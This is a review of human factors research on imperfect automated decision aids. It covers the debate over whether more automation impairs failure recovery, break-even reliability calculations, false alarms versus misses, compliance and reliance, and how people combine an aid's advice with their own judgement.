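In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the 18 experiments had used participants other than students, and that those four showed little sign of a trade-off. The icing experiment had a routine score of +1, two others scored 0, and one scored −.82, meaning that performance fell as automation increased. Only one of the four measured return to manual control, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the ranking might predict performance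 in simple laboratory tasks, but saw no basis for applying it to complex work.

The row of zeros is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the four experiments had six participants, and another had three in each condition. With so few people, even a substantial effect could fail to reach significance and appear in the table as a zero. These scores are therefore nearly useless for judging whether professionals are susceptible to the effect.

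Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full control-room simulator. Eight crews used a computerized procedure system at four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual. They had to test the plant's pressure relief system, in which one valve stuck open. The right response was to block the line by closing a second valve. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the stuck valve relevant again, giving crews that had not dealt with it further chances to do so.

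More automation had no significant effect on workload or on how crews handled the failure. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, contrary to the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about generalizing the lumberjack effect from simple tasks to complex ones.

In their reply, Wickens and colleagues argued that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure, because the valve broke while the procedure system kept running and gave no false instructions. A crew dealing with broken equipment might well do better with more help from a working aid, so finding no harm in that case would not show what happens when the aid itself fails. This is their best argument, and it applies especially to wrong advice, which the experiment did not test.

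The nuclear researchers answered that the stuck valve did stop the automation. The procedure system could not move to the next step until the valve closed, so the crew lost its support, whatever the cause. One prominent critic accepted the rest of the reply by Wickens and colleagues but agreed that this kind of failure was representative of many real ones. The experiment is best understood as a test of what crews do when a fault in the plant halts their aid. That matters in practice, but it is a different problem from noticing that a working aid has given wrong advice.

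A more straightforward defect is that the 2020 experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show the gain that a trade-off requires alongside the loss. The 2018 article by Jamieson and Skraaning listed what appears to be the same experiment with a score of 0 for routine performance. If the same behaviour can count as routine performance in one article and failure performance in another, researchers need to define the two more clearly before more data will settle much.

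Wickens and colleagues also questioned whether eight crews were enough to detect an effect. The nuclear researchers conceded that the original test might have been weak and added data from two more scenarios in the same series. The larger analysis had a calculated power of 94%, and degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). A large effect in this setting is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one could still be present, because power is calculated for an effect of a particular size.

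The awareness result is harder to defend. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. The nuclear researchers replied that no measure of awareness has been properly validated for this kind of work, and that the meta-analysis had itself used errors as an indirect measure. The second point is a fair criticism of the meta-analysis, but ratings of importance still don't measure what the crews knew at the time. The evidence that automation improved their awareness is therefore weak, though the experiment still found no harm from automation.

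The operators reported more trouble staying involved in the task as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought this deserved more attention because the questions were directly about the problems their theory predicts. The nuclear researchers suggested that the crews might have disliked an unfamiliar system. Either could be true. Experienced operators may sense a risk that doesn't show up in a few scenarios, but their ratings can't show that they would have performed worse.

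Critics of the nuclear experiment also point to accidents. One critic classified 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation and attributed 58% to pilots losing track of what was happening. These cases show that experienced professionals can lose track in real work, but not that this becomes more common with more automation, because a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which pilots noticed the failure and recovered.

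By 2024 the argument had moved to what should count as an automation failure. The nuclear researchers proposed three broad groups of failure. In the first, part of the automation stops working. In the second, the automation works as designed but has bad data or meets conditions its designers did not foresee. In 2009, for example, a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 to reduce power too early on its approach to Amsterdam. In the third, the design misleads users, for example by hiding which mode the automation is in.

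Fifteen commentaries followed, and several objected that the groups overlap. A hidden mode, for example, can be both a flaw in the logic and a failure of communication. None of the commentators defended the narrow range of failures in existing experiments. Laboratory aids usually fail at random, with no cause a participant could discover. A controller at work may learn that a conflict detector is less reliable in bad weather and watch it more closely when a storm approaches. Students cannot learn such patterns from random failures, so their results may exaggerate how badly an experienced operator would cope. Experienced operators also see fewer failures, which may make them worse at catching an unexpected one.

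The closest tests of professionals using an aid that was wrong are the two icing experiments with pilots. Only the first fits the lumberjack effect.

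## How accurate the aid must be to help

An aid that errs too often lowers people's accuracy instead of raising it. How often is too often depends on three figures: people's accuracy without the aid (*h*), their accuracy when the aid is right (*a*) and their accuracy when it is wrong (*b*). An aid of reliability *r* helps if

*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b* > *h*.

The left side is overall accuracy with the aid. Rearranging gives the break-even reliability, which the aid has to exceed:

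*r* > (*h* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

The fraction is the accuracy people lose when the advice is wrong, divided by the gap between their accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice.

In the targeting experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, participants scored 89% without the aid and about 70% when its advice was wrong. Suppose they scored 95% when it was right. The break-even reliability would then be (0.89 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70), or 76%. If those scores stayed the same whatever the aid's reliability, an aid that was right 80% of the time would raise overall accuracy to 90%, and one that was right 60% of the time would lower it to 85%.

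| Case | Alone (*h*) | Advice right (*a*) | Advice wrong (*b*) | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting, assuming *a* is 95% | 89% | 95% | 70% | 76% |
| Targeting, assuming *a* is 99% | 89% | 99% | 70% | 66% |
| Icing, approaches without a stall | 70% | 82% | 11% | 83% |
| Someone who always copies the aid | 89% | 100% | 0% | 89% |

The assumed value of *a* differs by four points between the first two rows, but the threshold differs by ten. The third row uses the stall rates from Sarter and Schroeder's first icing experiment. The displays in that experiment were right 70% of the time, but they needed to be right 83% of the time to help pilots. Someone who copies every answer from an aid benefits only if the aid is more accurate than they are on their own.

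At the other extreme, if wrong advice never misleads a person, *b* equals *h* and the threshold is zero. When two answers are equally likely, even a 60% reliable aid carries some information, so someone who weighted it correctly would not lose accuracy by having it. A threshold well above 50% in such a task therefore comes from the way people use advice.

### Reliability changes how people use the aid

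A designer can use the three figures measured on one version of an aid to calculate how reliable the next version must be only if *a* and *b* stay the same when reliability changes. But *b* probably changes, since wrong recommendations in the targeting experiment did more harm when the aid was more reliable.

In principle, a more reliable aid could therefore lead to worse decisions. Suppose an aid's reliability rises from 80% to 85%, and users respond by checking it less, so that their accuracy with wrong advice falls from 70% to 50%. If they still score 95% with right advice, their overall accuracy falls from 90% to about 88%, which is below the 89% they would get alone. The break-even point rises from 76% to 87%, just above the improved aid's reliability. A drop this large is hypothetical, and less checking might also raise *a* slightly, because people who simply copy a right answer can't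 reject it by mistake.

A more reliable aid may also lead expert users to make more mistakes. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, tested 12 expert radar image analysts with an aid that marked possible targets. When the aid was more reliable, the analysts found more of the real targets but also reported more targets that were not there. They may have accepted more of the aid's marks, both correct and incorrect.

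### The 70% figure

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, tried to find how reliable an aid must be to be better than no aid. They pooled 35 comparisons between an imperfect aid and no aid from 16 studies. In all of them, participants could see the raw data and knew that the aid could err.

Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. In a few studies with several reliability levels, they also gave scores of +2 or −2. For example, if people did worse with an 80% reliable aid than alone, and worse still with a 60% reliable one, the 80% aid scored −1 and the 60% aid scored −2. A straight line fitted to these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

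The interval from 63% to 77% describes the uncertainty about the reliability at which aids break even on average. A new aid in a new task could break even outside that range, although later researchers often cite 70% as the level below which an aid is worse than no aid.

The US Federal Aviation Administration had a practical reason to revisit the figure. It was considering whether to show the warnings of its Conflict Probe, a program that predicts when aircraft will come too close, on controllers' main radar display. For this purpose Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, kept nine of the 16 studies, added three and analysed 34 comparisons. They replaced the significance scores with Cohen's *d*, the difference between average performance with and without the aid divided by the standard deviation. Their line was

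*d* = 7.11 × *r* − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

The two estimates are close, but they share nine studies, so each provides little independent confirmation of the other. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because Rein and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling the 34 comparisons as if they were independent, although many came from the same experiment.

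A more serious weakness is that only two of the 12 studies found any negative effects. Both came from Wickens and Dixon's own research group and used similar simulated flight tasks. They also supplied every comparison with an aid less than 65% reliable, and without them the data show no crossover from harm to benefit.

In both studies, the aid supported a lower-priority task that pilots did alongside others. When participants had only the aided task to do, every comparison favoured the aid. The least reliable aids were thus also the ones people used while doing other tasks, and the regression cannot separate the effect of reliability from that of workload. Some of the apparent effect of low reliability may be due to heavy workload.

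### The same aid under low and high workload

Wickens and Dixon found that reliability made more difference when workload was high. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) gives an idea of how much more. In its experiment, 39 student pilots navigated a simulated drone, searched the ground for camouflaged targets and watched a set of gauges for ten system failures. One group had no help with the gauges. A second had sound alerts that were always right, and two more had alerts that were 60% reliable, with one group's alerts prone to false alarms and the other's to misses.

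| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | 60%, prone to false alarms | 60%, prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

In quiet periods, the 60% reliable alerts did no harm and cut response time by more than half. But when failures occurred during target inspection, pilots with these alerts detected far fewer of them than pilots with no alerts. Each group had about ten pilots, and each pilot had only ten failures to find, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The reversal is still too large to ignore, and no single reliability threshold can describe it.

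Alerts appeal most to people who are too busy to watch the gauges, but the same people are too busy to check whether an alert is true. They may also stop responding to alerts that are right. In the formula, *a* then falls as well as *b*. If *a* drops below *h*, people would do better without the aid even when its advice is right.

### Aids below 70% that helped

Other experiments have found benefits from aids less accurate than the supposed minimum. Rein and colleagues list a 2001 visual-search experiment by Galster and colleagues in which an aid that was right 67% of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations, an unusually large effect. De Visser and Parasuraman (2007) also found that an aid that was right less than 70% of the time could help people supervising several uninhabited vehicles who could still see the raw data.

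An aid can also help people who don't trust its judgment. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005), 27 experienced US Navy personnel did a simulated air-defence task on a crowded screen. A program continuously assessed how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. The participants distrusted its assessments enough to spot-check them, and the dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats. But they responded to threats 25% sooner with the dimming, and 25 of the 27 preferred to have it.

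If the program's assessments rarely change people's judgments, *b* stays close to *h* and the program's errors reduce accuracy only slightly. People benefit by looking at the likely threats first. An aid used this way can make many more errors and still help than one whose answers people accept.

Access to the raw data can't fully explain why some of these aids helped and others didn't, because Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which people had that access. People also need time to use the data. The Navy participants could still see a dimmed aircraft on the screen they were already watching, whereas the drone pilots had to turn from their search to look at the gauges.

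### Difficulty and speed

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, varied both the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Thirty-six students had up to two seconds to judge whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. Two of the four shapes were easy to classify, and the two in between were difficult. In aided trials, a cartoon figure above the shape suggested an answer. One figure was right 82% of the time and another 50%. Each student did 400 trials with each aid and 400 without, in separate sessions, and learned after every trial whether the answer was right.

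On difficult shapes, accuracy with the 82% aid was about two percentage points higher than with the 50% aid and one point higher than with no aid, but the one-point gain was not statistically significant. On easy shapes, students did slightly worse with the 82% aid than alone, but this difference was not significant either. The second experiment, with 36 more students, mixed the two aids and the unaided trials in random order. The 82% aid clearly improved accuracy on difficult shapes (*d* = 0.63 compared with no aid). It again made no significant difference on easy shapes, where students had little room to improve because they already got nearly everything right.

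The first experiment may understate the harm from wrong advice. Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who scored below 50% on difficult shapes when the 82% aid was wrong, judging that they were not actively engaged in the task. But students who followed the aid heavily would also be expected to score low on those trials. Even with the four students excluded, wrong advice from the 82% aid lowered accuracy significantly, while wrong advice from the 50% aid did not. This is further evidence that *b* falls as reliability rises.

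Neither aid saved time. In the first experiment, students answered about as quickly with the 82% aid as alone, and more slowly with the 50% aid. With the 82% aid, they took longer to answer when its advice was wrong than when it was right, by 77 milliseconds on difficult shapes and 50 milliseconds on easy ones. In the second experiment, students were slower with either aid than with none.

An average can hide a gain among the fastest or slowest answers, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of response times. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of answers that people have given by time *t*. Their measure was

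*C*(*t*) = ln *F*(*t*) without the aid / ln *F*(*t*) with the aid.

If people have given 50% of their answers by 600 milliseconds when working alone and 60% when using the aid, *C* is −0.69 / −0.51, or about 1.4. A value above 1 means people answer sooner with the aid, and below 1 means they answer later. Summarized over all response times, *C* did not differ significantly from 1 when the advice was right. Wrong advice slowed people on easy shapes in the first experiment and on both kinds of shape in the second.

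Accuracy and speed therefore need separate break-even points. An aid saves time on average only if right advice saves more time in total than wrong advice loses. Right advice did not make these students faster, so even a perfect aid might not have saved them any time. The drone alerts saved several seconds because they signalled when pilots should look at a different part of the screen. People don't have to search for a shape in the middle of the screen, and a suggestion beside it gives them more to read.

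The 50% aid was equivalent to a coin toss, since there were only two possible answers. Yet in the second experiment, people were not significantly more or less accurate with it than without it. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, also found that a 60% reliable aid did not improve people's ability to tell signals from non-signals, while aids at 85% and 96% did. In simple tasks with no competing work, people may be able to ignore a poor aid, so that it neither helps nor does much harm.

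### A percentage as a design rule

A fixed minimum reliability, such as the 70% rule, can be misleading even when tasks differ only in difficulty. Suppose people find 60% of targets in a cluttered image alone, 90% when an aid is right and 40% when it is wrong. The break-even reliability is 40%, so an aid that is right 60% of the time would raise their overall accuracy to 70%, but a designer following the rule would reject it. Now suppose that in an easy task they score 98% alone, 99% with right advice and 90% with wrong advice. The aid would have to be right about 89% of the time to break even, so one that is right 75% of the time would meet the 70% minimum but lower their accuracy to about 97%.

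The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In the targeting example, people made errors on 11% of decisions when working alone, 5% with right advice and 30% with wrong advice. If a mistake made on wrong advice did three times as much damage as any other, the break-even reliability would rise from 76% to 93%. With a more reliable aid, the analysts in Setter and colleagues' study found more targets but also raised more false alarms, so whether they were better off depends on how much harm a missed target and a false alarm each do.

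An aid's measured reliability can itself depend on which cases the designer counts. The engineers who tested the Conflict Probe in one set of traffic recordings included every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, although a conflict means coming within five miles and 1,000 feet. They therefore counted the program as correct when it gave no alert for two aircraft 24 miles apart, though few controllers would want help with such a pair. Its reliability was above 72% when all such silences were counted as correct and below 39% when none were counted. Those two figures are the top and bottom of Rein and colleagues' interval for the break-even point. Rein and colleagues recommended asking controllers which pairs belong in the test, so that a correct silence counts only if it gives the controller useful information.

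## False alarms and misses have different effects

The Conflict Probe's measured reliability depended on how many cases without an alarm the engineers counted as correct. An aid can be right much more often, or much less often, when it gives no alarm than when it gives one, and this difference affects how people use it.

### What an alarm or a silence is worth

Researchers describe these aids with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how a person or machine tells real events from background noise. When there is danger, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss; when there is none, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

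Suppose an aid monitors 1,000 situations, of which 5% are dangerous. It detects 90% of the dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of the safe situations.

| | Danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 hits | 95 false alarms | 140 |
| Silence | 5 misses | 855 correct rejections | 860 |

The aid is right 900 times out of 1,000, so it is 90% reliable. But only 45 of its 140 alarms are true, so its positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true) is 32%. Its negative predictive value (the share of silences that are correct) is 855 out of 860, or 99.4%. Someone who knew only that the aid was 90% reliable would greatly overestimate how often its alarms are true.

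The positive predictive value (PPV) is low because danger is rare. If *p* is the share of situations that are dangerous, *H* the share of dangers detected and *F* the share of safe situations that set off an alarm, then

PPV = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

If danger were present in half of all situations, the same aid would have a PPV of 90%. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors often have a low PPV. Danger is usually much more common in laboratory experiments than at work, so a larger share of the alarms that participants hear are true.

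Designers can also trade one kind of error for the other. An aid typically calculates a quantity, such as how close two aircraft will come, and sounds when the result crosses a threshold. With a stricter threshold, the aid in the example might detect only 70% of the dangers but raise false alarms in only 2% of the safe situations. Its PPV would double to 65% and its reliability would rise to 97%, but it would miss 15 dangers instead of five. Even an aid that never sounded would be 95% reliable, because only 5% of the situations are dangerous.

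The aid in the example separates danger from safety about equally well at both thresholds. Signal detection theory measures this ability by *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A detector that guesses has a *d*′ of 0, and the aid has a *d*′ of about 2.6 at both thresholds.

Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007) that designers usually set a low alarm threshold because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms. In some air traffic systems, well over half of the alarms may be false.

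### Compliance and reliance

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a warning indicator in a task that resembled controlling a production process. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. They found invalid warnings especially hard to ignore when the warning was part of the display they were judging. Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, compliance and reliance.

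Compliance is acting as the aid says when it raises an alarm, and reliance is taking no action when it raises none. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), also by Meyer, uses the example of a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can make the engine fail. A pilot who complies deals with the ice when the warning comes on, and one who relies on the warning does nothing about ice while the warning is off. A series of false warnings gives the pilot reason to doubt the next one, but no reason to suspect ice while the warning is off. If the engine ices up without a warning, the pilot has reason to suspect ice even when the warning is off, but can still believe the warning when it comes on.

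False alarms should make people respond to alarms more slowly or ignore them altogether, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Misses should make people watch the raw data while the aid is silent, which takes attention away from other work.

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, in which people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems with an aid. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse detection of system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent.

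In the 2005 drone experiment, alerts prone to false alarms led busy pilots to miss more than half of the system failures. Wickens and colleagues also recorded where the pilots looked.

| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the gauges, low workload | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Looking at the target-search window, low workload | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
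| Time until first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |

Pilots with miss-prone alerts watched the gauges even more than pilots with no alerts did. When an alert sounded, they looked as quickly as pilots with perfect alerts, while pilots with false-alarm-prone alerts took about four times as long. These results fit Meyer's distinction.

But the pilots with false-alarm-prone alerts also watched the gauges about twice as much as those with perfect alerts, even during quiet periods. Wickens and colleagues suspected that false alarms had made these pilots distrust the whole system. A simpler possible explanation is that these alerts also missed one of the ten failures, which gave the pilots some reason to keep watching.

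### When false alarms weaken both responses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, removed this ambiguity by giving each imperfect aid only one kind of error. Their 32 students used a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring a gauge. The gauge's safe range changed on every trial, so the students had to work out whether the reading was outside it. Half of the 80 trials had a failure. Some students had no aid and others had a perfect one. The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 safe trials. The miss-prone aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

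Both imperfect aids were 60% reliable. The false-alarm-prone aid was correct in 56% of its alarms and always correct when silent, while the miss-prone aid was always correct when it gave an alarm and correct 56% of the time when silent. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

Misses did not affect compliance. After a true alarm, students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.91 seconds for unaided students on the corresponding trials, and were also worse than the unaided students at telling failures from safe readings (*d*′ of 2.04 compared with 3.03).

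The false-alarm-prone aid also seemed to reduce reliance. It never missed a failure, so students could safely ignore the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet their average tracking error before any alarm or failure was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and between 98 and 131 for the other two groups. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not significant, but false alarms disrupted tracking at least as much as misses did. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) also found that false alarms affected more than compliance.

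Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Frequent alarms may simply interrupt other work. False alarms may damage trust in the whole aid because people notice them at once, while a miss can go unnoticed. Students may also have looked at the gauge early so they could judge the next alarm faster.

Dixon and colleagues doubted this last reason because students with the false-alarm-prone aid took longer to respond. But the students might have taken even longer without preparing. The aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always between five and 12 seconds after the start, and its alarms were only slightly more likely to be true than false. So it made sense to work out the safe range in advance, even for someone who fully trusted the aid's silences. An aid that had the same PPV but rarely sounded would be a better test, because students would have little reason to prepare for its alarms.

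Some evidence suggests that false alarms do more damage than misses because they are easier to notice. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes a 2006 experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which easy misses and easy false alarms had similar effects on trust. False alarms may therefore do no more damage than misses when both are equally obvious.

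An aid that marks a location can miss a fault and raise a false alarm at the same time. The train article also describes a 2024 fault-detection experiment by Müller and colleagues, in which the aid sometimes marked a sound area instead of the faulty one. The resulting drop in performance was larger than the drops from a miss and a false alarm added together, perhaps because the false mark drew people away from the real fault.

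### When more false alarms help

Wickens and Colcombe found a case in which accepting more false alarms improved performance. In each of two experiments, twelve student pilots did a tracking task while monitoring a display of nearby aircraft, and clicked on any that would come within three miles. An aid that was right about 75% of the time warned them of conflicts. It made as many misses as false alarms in the first experiment, and four false alarms for every miss in the second.

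The pilots in the second experiment were much better at telling conflicts from safe aircraft (*d*′ of 3.38 versus 1.89). Their average tracking error was also lower (245 versus 274). Fewer misses probably let them spend less time watching the traffic display, as Meyer's distinction predicts.

The improvement in detection is too large to explain easily. The second aid was slightly more sensitive, but its *d*′ was only about 1.5. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots responded later to an aid with more false alarms and so had more time to see where each aircraft was going. But average response times did not differ significantly between the two experiments. Different pilots took part in each experiment, so some of the improvement may be due to differences between the pilots rather than the threshold.

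The lower threshold also did little harm in this task because conflicts were so common, with about half of the aircraft on a conflicting course. Even with four false alarms for every miss, about 70% of the alarms were true. The second aid detected 91% of the conflicts and sounded for 47% of the safe aircraft. If only 5% of aircraft were in conflict, its PPV would be 9%, so pilots would hear about ten false alarms for every true one. Its negative predictive value would be 99.1%, compared with 98.4% for the aid with balanced errors, so its silences would be only slightly more trustworthy, while pilots would have many more alarms to deal with.

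Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to rare events where fewer than half of the alarms are true. Extra false alarms are also likely to do more harm when people are too busy to check them, as the drone pilots were. They are easier to justify when responding to one does much less harm than a miss. For example, an automatic train may lose only some time by braking for an empty track, but it may kill a person it fails to detect.

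### How closely people follow the predictive values

Schuler's 2024 dissertation includes a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. It separates cases where people followed the aid without looking at the raw data (blind compliance and blind reliance) from cases where they checked it.

| Response | Change for each 10-point rise in predictive value | Articles |
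|---|---|---|
| Blind compliance with alarms | +7.4 points | 12 |
| Checking after alarms | −5.2 points | 3 |
| Blind reliance on silences | +8.9 points | 9 |
| Checking after silences | −9.0 points | 2 |

The first two rows refer to the PPV and the last two to the negative predictive value. The corresponding regression slopes are .74, −.52, .89 and −.90. People therefore adjust to how often alarms and silences are correct. Checking seemed to depend more on the accuracy of silences than of alarms, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (*p* = .08), and comparing three articles with two is not enough to settle the question.

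Schuler also describes a 2010 chemical-plant simulation by Gérard and Manzey. Blind compliance fell by about 25% when the positive predictive value dropped from 90% to 70%, which tripled the share of alarms that were wrong, from 10% to 30%. Blind reliance fell by the same amount when the negative predictive value dropped from 98% to 93%, and the share of silences that were wrong rose 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7%. If people respond to how many times more often the aid is wrong, they were about equally sensitive to both errors. They seem more sensitive to misses if the changes are compared in percentage points, 20 for alarms and 5 for silences.

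A rough calculation using the slope for blind compliance shows how a low threshold can backfire. In the example with 50 dangers, the stricter threshold raised the PPV from 32% to 65%, which would raise blind compliance by about 24 points. Someone who follows 90% of the strict aid's alarms and ignores the rest would act on about 32 dangers. With the lower threshold, they would follow only 66% of the alarms and act on about 30 dangers, even though the aid detects ten more. In practice, people often check an alarm before deciding whether to ignore it, so they may lose time instead of missing dangers.

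In the meta-analysis, people mostly followed alarms blindly when the PPV was above about 70% and mostly checked them when it was lower. For silences, the change came at about 60%. Schuler takes this as a sign that people check appropriately, because 70% is also often cited as the reliability at which an aid breaks even. But that figure refers to overall reliability, not PPV. Whether someone should check also depends on how much time and effort checking takes.

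### When checking is worth the cost

In Schuler's experiment, students had to interrupt one task to check an aid's advice about another. The 125 students, 25 in each of five conditions, controlled a simulated drone for 100 ten-second trials. On each trial they could earn up to ten points for tracking a target and up to five for correctly reporting whether four photographs showed a threat. An aid signalled "threat" or "no threat" at the start of each trial. Students could check the photographs, which were always accurate, but could not see the tracking task while they did so.

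The aid detected 80% of threats and raised false alarms on 40% of safe trials in every condition. Only the frequency of threats changed, from 10% to 50% of trials.

| Threats | Overall reliability | PPV | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 18% | 96% |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 92% |
| 30% | 66% | 46% | 87% |
| 40% | 68% | 57% | 82% |
| 50% | 70% | 67% | 75% |

Reliability rose by only eight points across the five conditions while the PPV more than tripled.

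To find the best strategy, Schuler compared the expected points from each response to an alarm. A correct answer earned five points and a wrong one earned none. Following the alarm without checking therefore earned 5 × PPV points on average, and ignoring it without checking earned 5 × (1 − PPV). Checking guaranteed the five points but lost an estimated 3.97 points in tracking, leaving 1.03. That beats following the alarm only if the PPV is below 21%, and beats ignoring it only if the PPV is above 79%. No PPV meets both conditions, so students should never have checked an alarm. They should have followed alarms in the two conditions with a PPV above 50%, ignored them in the other three, and always relied on the system when it was silent.

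If checking had carried a two-point deduction, it would have earned a net three points and been the best response to any alarm with a PPV between 40% and 60%. Under this scoring, checking can be the best response only if the deduction is less than 2.5 points, half the value of a correct answer.

The estimate of 3.97 points may be too high. Schuler calculated it by comparing tracking scores on trials with and without a check. Students checked more at the start of the session, when they were less practised at tracking, so part of the difference may come from inexperience. Students who found tracking difficult may also have checked more often.

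The students moved towards the calculated optimum but were still far from it at the end. Where threats were rarest, they blindly followed 26% of alarms in the first 25 trials and 6% in the last 25. Where threats were most common, that share rose from 34% to 54%. Reliance rose in every condition. But students still checked 40% to 65% of alarms in the last quarter, depending on the condition. They had to learn the predictive values from feedback, although Schuler gave some participants such information in a later experiment.

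People's responses also varied more than the averages show. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory, Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, used one aid with a PPV of 70%. Average blind compliance rose from 29% to 54%, but by the last quarter 16 of the 41 participants blindly followed more than 90% of the alarms and 15 blindly followed fewer than 10%. Some of the 15 may have been checking nearly every alarm, so they had not necessarily rejected the aid.

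The calculated best strategy also depends on how the experimenter values a miss. When threats appeared on only 10% of trials, the best strategy was to ignore every alarm and rely on every silence, which meant never reporting a threat. This was right 90% of the time but missed every threat, which few people running a real surveillance mission would accept. If each miss had carried a 20-point penalty, checking an alarm in that condition would have been the best response. It would have earned 1.03 points on average, even after subtracting the estimated 3.97 points lost by checking, compared with 0.9 for complying and 0.5 for ignoring the alarm.

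## How people combine the advice with their own judgement

Schuler's students could check the aid against photographs that were always accurate. In many other tasks the raw data are ambiguous, and a person who studies them carefully can still be wrong. That person has to combine two fallible opinions, their own and the aid's. To judge how well people do this, researchers first calculate the best performance they could achieve by combining the two.

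### The best possible result

The calculation uses sensitivity, *d*′, the measure of how well a person or an aid tells signals from non-signals. If half of all cases are signals and the judge favours neither answer, a *d*′ of 1.5 gives 77% correct answers and a *d*′ of 3.0 gives 93%.

Suppose a person with a *d*′ of 1.5 works with an aid whose *d*′ is 3.0. In each case both have some evidence, on a scale where its random variation has a standard deviation of 1. The best rule is to multiply each one's evidence by their sensitivity and add the results. The average gap between signals and non-signals is then 1.5² + 3.0² = 11.25, and the standard deviation of the total is √11.25, or 3.35. Dividing the first by the second gives a combined *d*′ of 3.35. In general,

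*d*′ (combined) = √(*d*′ (person)² + *d*′ (aid)²).

A *d*′ of 3.35 gives 95% correct answers. The person gains 18 percentage points by using the aid, but scores only two points higher than the aid would alone.

The formula assumes that the random errors in the two sets of evidence are independent. If the person and the aid find the same cases hard, the person has less to add. In this example, a correlation of 0.5 would lower the best possible *d*′ to 3.0, which the aid reaches alone. The formula also assumes that both sets of evidence follow normal curves with equal variance, and that the aid reports how strong its evidence is.

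Many aids give only a yes or a no, which lowers the best *d*′ that a person and an aid can reach together. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, found that subtracting 0.3 × *d*′ (person) × *d*′ (aid) under the square root gives a good approximation of this lower limit. In the example, the best possible *d*′ falls to about 3.15, or 94% correct. They also found that a person and an aid gain most from each other when they are about equally good. If both have a *d*′ of 1, they can reach about 1.3 together. The same person would reach only 1.08 with an aid at 0.5, and only 2.06 with an aid at 2.

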